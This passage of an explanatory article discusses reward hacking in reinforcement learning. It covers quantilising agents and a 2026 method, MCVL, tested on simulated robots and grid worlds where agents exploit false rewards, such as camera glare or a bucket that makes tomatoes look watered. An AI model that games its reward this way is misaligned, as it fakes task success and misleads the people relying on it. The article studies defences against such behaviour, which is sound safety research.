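
| Agent | Good tiles | Observed reward | True reward |
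|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 4 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

With four good tiles, the result is close to what theory predicts. The agent has a four in five chance of choosing a good tile, which gives an average of 0.72. The average doesn't show that in about one run in five, the agent settles on the false tile and stays there. A company with 100 such robots would have about 20 that did nothing useful.

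The results with one good tile are puzzling. No tile was worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 should select the same two tiles, and choosing evenly between them should give about 0.45. A true reward of 0.05 means the agent nearly always chose the false tile. Perhaps it didn't estimate the tiles' values accurately enough to choose evenly.

For the warehouse, the main difficulty is that near-identical strategies count separately. If a robot knows a thousand ways to earn a high reward and only one uses glare, a random choice is fairly safe. If 200 of them are slightly different angles that all produce glare, the risk is 20%. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a general version that chooses among strategies with different sources of reward, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation it needs. Training is another obstacle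 because it would reinforce whichever way scored highest and gradually undo the random choice.

### Judging a lesson by present values

Before learning from an experience, an agent could check whether doing so would improve or worsen its behavior by its current standards. Suppose glare on an open box earns the robot an unexpected point. If the robot already values closed boxes, it could predict that learning from this point would make it pack fewer closed boxes, and therefore ignore it.

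Researchers had discussed this idea for years, mostly in theory. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a working training method, MCVL. The agent first uses experiences without any tampering to train a reward model $R$, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function $Q$, which estimates the total reward still to come.

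When an experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same number of steps, but only one learns from the new experience. The method then simulates how each copy would behave for $n$ steps and scores the result with the original agent's $R$ and $Q$:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

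If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower on average, the agent discards the experience and starts a new attempt. Otherwise it keeps the experience and trains on it.

If the score of each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the method rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and accepts every one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many accepted experiences could each do a little harm. The method also doesn't check rewards close to the prediction, so small falsifications can go undetected, as they can within the tachograph's margin of 10 km/h.

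Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. For the robots, they added faults that gave false rewards under conditions that random movement rarely produces. The agents could therefore collect their first experiences, with accurate rewards, by moving at random.

| Simulated robot | False reward | Training time without MCVL | Training time with MCVL |
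|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for a target | 50 points for keeping its tip in a certain spot for 15 steps, like holding down a button | 75 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Four-legged walker | 10 times the contact force when it hits the ground hard at speed, like an overloaded motion sensor | 68 minutes | 206 minutes |
| Two-legged runner | 1 point per millimetre that its front end is below a reference height, when low and fast, like a speed sensor too close to the ground | 65 minutes | 272 minutes |

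The standard method learned to exploit the false rewards. Agents trained with MCVL did about as well in all seven tasks as agents trained on the true reward, which MCVL never received. The two-legged runner's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. One of the runner's ten runs and two of the walker's ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. The main drawback was training time, which rose by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

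A much simpler method did almost as well on the robots. Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward model on early experiences, when the rewards were still accurate, then froze it and used its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three with robots. Unlike MCVL, it failed badly in a grid world where the frozen model had learned the wrong reward. Most of the protection against the simulated sensor faults seems to have come from starting with clean data, not from comparing the two copies.

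MCVL depends on the clean data. In one grid world, all ten runs avoided the false reward after 300 training steps in a version without that reward. Without this training, MCVL did no better than the standard method. It would also accept a reward that the model had already learned to value wrongly, such as the boat's targets in the lagoon, so it offers little protection against specification gaming present from the start.

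In another experiment, replacing the reward of a suspicious experience with a large penalty worked less well than discarding the experience. The penalty taught the copies to avoid the trick, so they no longer showed what learning from it would lead to, which made the check less reliable.

MCVL did give up less than an older approach that penalises an agent for behaving differently from a trusted one. In the world with rocks and diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found no penalty in any of the ten runs that was strong enough to rule out tampering but weak enough to allow the best honest behaviour.

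The checks would be hard to carry out on a physical robot. For the walker and the runner, each check took 20,000 training updates and up to 200,000 simulated steps. In nearly all the tests, the simulation followed the exact rules of the environment. A simulation learned from data also worked, but the researchers tried it only in one simple grid world.

In the grid world most similar to the warehouse camera, an agent has to water tomatoes but can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented this only when the simulation kept track of which tomatoes were really wet. Otherwise the copy in the bucket would have seen a perfect garden and scored well. The warehouse would likewise need a simulation that records whether the lid is closed, however the box looks to the camera. With one, it could train the robot in simulation and take the reward directly from that record,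 as *CriticHack* did with the drawers.
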